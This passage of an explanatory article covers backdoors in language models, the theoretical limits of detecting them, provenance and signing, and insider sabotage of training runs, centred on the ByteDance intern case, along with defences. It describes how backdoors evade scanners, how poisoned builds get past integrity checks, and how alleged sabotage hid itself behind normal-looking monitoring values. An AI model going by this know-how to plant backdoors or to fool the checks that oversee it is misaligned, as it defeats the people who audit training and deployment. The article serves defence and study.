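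Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model and must decide whether a particular input is the trigger. They assume that the trigger is random and that the altered model differs from the original on no more than a small share ε of inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is roughly

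max( 1/2, 1 − c × VC × ε )

where c is a constant and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can represent. The defender can reach this level by training new models to imitate the suspect on random inputs, then checking whether they agree with it on the input in question. If the backdoor is rare enough, the imitations learn only the normal behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues' method relies on a similar idea.

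The formula gives the defender a strong guarantee when the models are simple and the backdoor is rare. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, VC × ε is 0.001, and the defender is almost always right. For large neural networks, VC is typically at least as large as the number of weights. With a billion weights and the same backdoor, VC × ε is then at least 1,000, and the guarantee is no better than random guessing.

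Defending against backdoors is harder when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse does not always hold, and they suggest small decision trees as a class that is easier to defend than to learn. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size. This cryptographic tool scrambles a program so that it still works but hides how it works, including any check for a trigger.

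Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test. They prove that no detector can work against every possible backdoor without some knowledge of the attacker, unless the number of possible inputs is very small. A model that responds unusually to an odd phrase might have a backdoor, or it might have learned a legitimate rule for handling, say, a company's product code. A detector needs some assumption about normal behaviour or likely attacks to tell the difference. Microsoft's scanner assumes, among other things, that triggers are short phrases and that models memorise poisoned examples.

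### Why scanners can still be useful

These theorems concern the worst case, which real attackers may not achieve. Most known backdoors in language models come from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which leaves traces that a cryptographic construction would avoid. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can't install a trigger check that is too hard to learn, and that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any check that training does install. If that is right, the impossibility results have little relevance to an attacker who supplies only a dataset.

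The argument is weaker for someone who publishes a finished model, because they can set the weights directly, as in the attack on individual neurons. Nobody has shown a practical way to hide a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model, but the theorems give no reason to think it impossible.

A positive scan is stronger evidence than a negative one. If a scanner recovers a phrase that makes the model misbehave, anyone can test the phrase and confirm the problem. If it finds nothing, the model may be clean or may contain a backdoor that doesn't fit the scanner's assumptions. Scanning every model in a public repository would still force attackers to use harder methods and catch those who copied a published attack.

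### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a buyer check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of the model file and signs it with a private key. The buyer calculates the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. A provenance record can add details of how the model was made, such as the base model, datasets and training code.

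flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* relies on this protection in a reply to Semgrep's essay. A malicious fine-tuned version has a new hash, so it can't affect customers who accept only the official release. The reply also points out that people who download weights can inspect them and keep a fixed copy, while customers of a hosted model usually can't tell whether the company has replaced it. Both are real advantages of open weights.

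Neither protects a company that chooses someone else's fine-tuned version because it performs better on the company's task. In the SilentCall scenario, the publisher is the attacker and would give the poisoned model a valid signature. A dataset that already contained poisoned examples when its publisher signed it also has a valid signature.

Incidents with ordinary software show that a trusted name isn't enough either. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases appeared under the name of Microsoft's own package for building agents. They stole access credentials for cloud and software-development services as soon as the programming language Python started. The attack was in the software around the model, so no scan of a model's weights would have found it. (Some model files can also run harmful code when a user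 opens them, which is a separate danger from a backdoor in the weights.)

Attackers may obtain genuine provenance records. Bansal reports in *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* that a worm that infected 73 packages used legitimate login tokens and provenance statements to get past integrity checks. If an intruder controls the system that builds and signs a package, that system will produce a correct record of a malicious build.

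Semgrep therefore calls for provenance standards and for independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training stages. The essay compares the problem to a compiler that Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described in 1984. The compiler inserted a backdoor into programs it translated, including new versions of itself, although the compiler's source code looked clean. A fine-tuned model can similarly inherit a backdoor from its base model, even if no one tampered with any later step.

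If someone discovers a backdoor in a base model or dataset, companies with good provenance records can find every model they built from it. The records also identify the original checkpoint, which Khilar's and Kumar's methods need for comparison.

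## Sabotage of a training run by an insider

A model can be damaged even if its provenance record is accurate, because an insider may have interfered with the training before anyone signed the result. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The intern admits stopping another intern's training jobs. Former colleagues make the more serious accusation that he spent months secretly making changes that looked like ordinary faults.

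### What ByteDance confirmed

The intern, Tian Keyu, was on ByteDance's advertising technology team. The story became public on 18 October 2024 through messages in several WeChat groups. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes the claim that hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance replied the next day. According to TechNode (2024), it confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training, but said that its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected and that the reported scale was exaggerated. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* dates the dismissal to August. According to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company did not give the true loss. The headline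 of Rogelberg's (2024) Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless presents damages of $10 million as fact.

Phoenix (凤凰网), a Chinese news site, reports that an internal notice on 5 November dated the attacks to June and July 2024. According to the notice, Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of the team's research projects. People inside ByteDance told the site that the company sued because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern.

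A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and, as SCMP reported, a public apology. Such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to Phoenix's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) ("The two sides differ over the 'poisoning' incident"). An earlier Phoenix article, citing Bloomberg's reading of the ruling, reports that he also forfeited his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so it is unclear whether he lost the wages in addition to that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in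 October 2026.

### Two accounts of the same months

Tian gave his own version in a podcast in October 2026. He said that a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing. He said he therefore had GPT write a program that stopped or stalled the intern's jobs. He denied tampering with anyone else's experiments.

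On the same day, former colleagues published a document that contradicts him. According to a column on the Chinese site Huxiu, five people signed it with their real names, including the lead author of the image-generation project LlamaGen and two joint lead authors of the video-generation project Goku. Phoenix checked the backgrounds of three witnesses and found that they fitted. By mid-October neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations.

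| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues | WeChat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 | – |
| Target | The team's research projects | One intern's jobs | LlamaGen, then Goku | More than 8,000 chips |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or stalling jobs about five times | Hidden changes to data, training code and installed software | Hacked code |
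| Cost | 8 million yuan claimed | Colleagues' time | Months of debugging | Tens of millions of dollars |

The WeChat figures are the least credible. Even by the colleagues' account, LlamaGen used fewer than 100 chips and Goku several hundred. ByteDance had good reason to claim its full loss in court, but it claimed about a ninth of the sum in Fortune's headline.

Choosing between the other accounts is harder. Tian first denied everything and later admitted to five incidents, which damages his credibility. His accusers' claims have also grown, from two months of attacks in testimony that ChinaTalk quoted in October 2024 to five months in *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, their report from that December. They may have found more evidence in the meantime. The first ruling doesn't settle which account is right, because either five stopped jobs or five months of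 sabotage could be a breach of contract.

### Why sabotage resembles ordinary failure

In a large training run, each machine computes gradients on its own share of the data, and the machines combine their results before each weight update. If one machine stalls, the others have to wait. A machine that fails once in 250 days is fairly reliable, but a job that needs 100 such machines will fail every two and a half days on average.

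Goku's trouble began roughly that way, according to the colleagues' document as summarised in Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) ("The two faces of Tian Keyu"). The run, on about 100 machines, at first broke down every two or three days. Later it lasted only two or three hours at a time, and the loss often shot up without warning. Such a steep rise in breakdowns suggests a new cause, but a faulty network switch or a bad software update could produce the same pattern. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the fault.

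Testing machines one at a time is a poor way to find a rare fault. Suppose a fault occurs somewhere among 100 machines every three hours, with every machine equally likely to be affected. Any one machine then shows it about once in 300 hours. Testing a suspect machine outside the cluster for three hours has a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and testing it for a full day has only about an 8% chance. The Goku team's suspect machines behaved normally when tested alone.

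The colleagues also allege that some changes hid their own effects. The training code took wrong steps while reporting normal values to the monitoring screens. The order of the data depended on the clock, so nobody could repeat a run exactly to find the error. In LlamaGen, noise in the stored text data ruined the pictures without triggering any alarm, and the lead researcher spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the storage system.

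Tian attended the debugging meetings throughout, according to the document. If he was the saboteur, he knew which explanation his colleagues would test next. Once developers suspect sabotage, they could therefore give the investigation to a small group from outside the project.

The speed of a change would be a poor guide to whether an insider has sabotaged a training run. Loss spikes are abrupt and often have harmless causes, while some of the alleged changes at ByteDance did their damage slowly. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies in four countries, gives a rule of thumb that gradual changes in performance are more likely to come from natural drift in the data and abrupt ones from an attacker, but that rule is for models already in use.

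### Limited access

Access control is the first safeguard. Developers give each person access only to the projects they work on and remove it when that person moves to other work. In the colleagues' account, Tian logged in to a machine belonging to the Goku team. If the machine had accepted only that team's accounts, he could not have got in that way. However, LlamaGen's data was in storage shared by the whole group, and a rule that let Tian do his own work there might also have let him alter other people's files.

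Legal Daily's *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审* (2026) ("Final ruling in Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model") describes a second Beijing case, involving an engineer surnamed Wang. His department moved to a new computer cluster in the summer of 2024, and the company told staff three times that they would lose the right to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the message, but his old login still worked in September, and he used it to enter another department's folder and order the system to delete everything in it.

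The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before anyone stopped it and affected 89 terabytes of data, including AI models and their training data. The department spent nearly 20 days recovering most of it. Wang said he had thought the cluster was abandoned. Prosecutors found messages in which he arranged to use the company's computers for someone else's project, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for that work. His sentence of five years and ten months became final on 26 June 2026, IT Home reports, and he must pay about 204,000 yuan in damages.

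Cancelling the old accounts would have prevented this. The case also shows why deletion is easier to handle than sabotage that degrades training. Everyone could see the next day that the files were gone, and backups or recovery tools can undo much of the harm. When a model appears to be training badly for ordinary reasons, its developers have no reason to suspect sabotage, so they won't restore a backup.

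Access rules also help protect against outsiders, who usually use an insider's credentials. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that an IBM team carried out on clients' training systems with the clients' permission. In every scenario, the team first obtained valid credentials, for example from a data scientist's computer, a shared folder or a public code repository. The malicious releases of Microsoft's agent package in 2026 stole similar credentials. Hawkins recommends separate accounts for training systems, a second login factor and access tokens that expire.

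These tests also showed that, on Amazon's machine-learning service, read-only access was enough to copy a model, but replacing it required write access to the storage. Blocking large outgoing transfers makes the weights harder to steal, but does not stop someone with write access from changing them in place.

### Review by a second person

Many developers require a colleague to approve any change to shared code. Hawkins describes a case without this step, in which his team used a stolen access token to edit a file in a client's code repository. The training system automatically fetched and ran the new version, which gave the team control of the training machine. If review had been mandatory, a colleague would have had to approve the edit before it ran, unless the stolen token could also approve changes.

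The same rule should cover configuration, such as the learning rate, the list of data files and the version of each software package. Changing a single number there can ruin a run as thoroughly as changing the code, and it looks more like an honest mistake.

Code review would probably have missed the change that exposed the ByteDance case. According to the colleagues, on 30 July 2024 an engineer found unauthorised edits in one machine's installed copy of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Developers rarely read through the libraries they install, and editing an installed copy doesn't change the files in the repository, where review takes place. Review would not have stopped what Tian admits doing either, since he could run a program that stalled someone's job without adding it to the project's code.

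### Isolated machines

Isolation makes it more likely that the code that runs is the code people reviewed. The developer builds a new training environment from an approved template for each job and doesn't let anyone log in while the job runs. An edit to an installed library is then gone when the next job starts. If each project also has its own storage, teams can't access each other's files.

LlamaGen's recovery suggests that such isolation would have helped. Z Finance reports that training became stable after the lead researcher stopped using the shared copy of a model, downloaded the original again and locked the permissions. He thought the problem was a storage fault at the time, so the isolation worked even though he didn't know about the sabotage.

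Attackers can then target the template and the start-up settings. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an administrator's stolen credentials were enough to attach a script that ran whenever a machine started, so a restart would have restored the attacker's access. Isolation also makes repairs harder, because engineers can't log in to a failing machine, and the Goku team spent months trying to repair failing machines. A compromise is to allow emergency logins that expire after a few hours and to discard the machine's environment afterwards.

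### Model files that can run code

Training systems constantly save and load model files. Some common formats, including Python's general-purpose Pickle format, can contain commands as well as numbers, and the computer runs those commands when it opens the file. Hawkins's team downloaded a client's model in Pickle format, added a command and put the file back. When the client's system deployed the model, the command gave the team remote control of the server.

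Formats such as safetensors remove this route because they store only arrays of numbers and their labels. Yicai mentions an online rumour that the ByteDance intern used malware connected with Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. ByteDance has not confirmed the rumour, but if it is true, a safer format might have blocked the malware.

A format of this kind does not protect a model's weights from tampering. If someone adds noise to the weights, safetensors will store the noisy values as it would the originals, so it would not have prevented the alleged damage to LlamaGen.

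### A chain of hashes

Hashes can reveal changes to a dataset. The NSA guidance advises developers to hash their datasets, have each person sign the revisions they make, and keep the records in an append-only ledger. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the data.

A separate hash for each file has a weakness, because someone who can replace both the file and its recorded hash leaves no trace. A chain makes this harder by including the previous code in each new one:

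code(t) = H( code(t − 1), file(t) )

where H is the hash function. A toy version shows how it works. Let a single number stand for each file, and let H multiply the previous code by 7, add the file's number and keep the remainder after division by 101. The chain starts from zero. Then suppose that an insider later changes checkpoint 1 from 25 to 26:

| File | Original number | Original code | Number after tampering | Recalculated code |
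|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 25 | 8 | 26 | 9 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 40 | 96 | 40 | 2 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 33 | 99 | 33 | 47 |

For checkpoint 1, for example, 7 × 12 + 25 is 109, which leaves a remainder of 8. The change alters every later code, so the last one is 47 instead of 99. An auditor who wrote down only the 99 can tell that the history has changed, and can trace the change to checkpoint 1 by comparing the old and new lists.

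The auditor's copy has to be somewhere the insider can't reach. Otherwise the insider can recalculate the whole column and replace the 99 with a 47. The toy function is also too weak for real use, because changing checkpoint 2 from 40 to 33 as well would bring its code back to 96 and hide the tampering. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

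Like a signature, the chain can't reveal data that was already harmful when someone approved it. Every later check of a poisoned dataset will still succeed, because the data hasn't changed since its approval. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but that advice predates the 250-document experiment, in which extra clean data made little difference.

Sabotage of the training code causes a similar problem. If altered code pushes the weights in the wrong direction, the next checkpoint is already damaged when the system first hashes it, so the chain accurately records a damaged checkpoint. Much of the sabotage that the colleagues allege at ByteDance is of this kind.

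Developers can catch some of this tampering by adding hashes of the code and the installed libraries to the chain at the start of each job. The edited copy of PyTorch would have had a different hash from the official release. According to Z Finance, the saboteur's tools restored the dates on altered files. That could defeat a check of modification dates, but it wouldn't affect a hash, which depends on the file's contents. The hash check must run from a system the insider can't alter, and a library edited after the job starts will go undetected until the next check.

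### Logs that an insider cannot rewrite

A login record linked Tian to the edited library. The colleagues say he was the only person who had logged in to the machine, apart from those responsible for it. When his manager asked why, he reportedly said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team found what they describe as a collection of sabotage programs in his personal folder.

The record evidently existed before that day, so the team could have found the unexpected login much earlier if anyone had checked it. Automatic rules can do some of this checking. Hawkins provides one that flags any account that lists a company's models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. Engineers sometimes do this for good reasons, so a person has to review the alerts, but there should be few because finished models are rarely replaced.

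Logs help only if the people they describe can't edit them. Hawkins advises sending logs to a central system at once, and developers can chain the entries in the same way as checkpoints, so that deleting one breaks every later code. These measures protect recorded entries but can't correct one that was false when it arrived, such as a normal-looking reading from an altered training program. Developers therefore need some measurements from outside the training program, such as evaluations of each checkpoint on a fixed set of questions, run on a separate machine.

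A log also identifies the account used, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. If Hawkins's team had wanted to sabotage a run with a data scientist's stolen credentials, the records would have pointed to the data scientist. Logs provide little evidence of intent, either. In Wang's case they could show who deleted the files, but prosecutors needed his private messages to answer the claim that the deletion was an accident.

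### Repeating selected training steps

The remaining check covers the training between one checkpoint and the next. An auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats that training on separate machines with the approved code and the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The ten general practices in the NSA guidance don't include this check.

For a single weight, ordinary training computes

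new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With an old weight of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 3, the new weight should be 1.7. Code that adds instead of subtracting gives 2.3. The auditor sees the difference immediately, but would have missed it by checking only hashes.

Repeating the whole run would double the computation, so the auditor repeats only a sample. The chance of finding tampering follows the same formula as an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. Suppose 1,001 checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 stretches, and the auditor repeats 30 of them, using 3% of the original computation. The chance of finding tampering is 96% if it affected 100 stretches, but 3% if it affected only one. The auditor can improve the odds by including the stretches just before a loss spike, along with some random ones so that a saboteur can't predict which stretches will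 go unchecked.

The method works only if the auditor can repeat the run. Different chips, or even the same chip on another day, may round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and a saboteur could try to keep the effects of any changes within that margin. If the order of the data depends on the clock, as the colleagues allege, the auditor can't repeat the run unless the system saved the actual order. That failure would be useful evidence, because the official version of the library produces the same order every time it starts from the same settings.

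The auditor also needs a clean copy of the software, since an altered library would produce the same errors again. Repeating the training would not reveal harmful data, which would give the same harmful result both times. It would also miss the conduct that Tian admits, because stopping a job wastes time and computing power but leaves the last saved checkpoint intact. To detect that conduct, a developer needs a record of who stopped the job.
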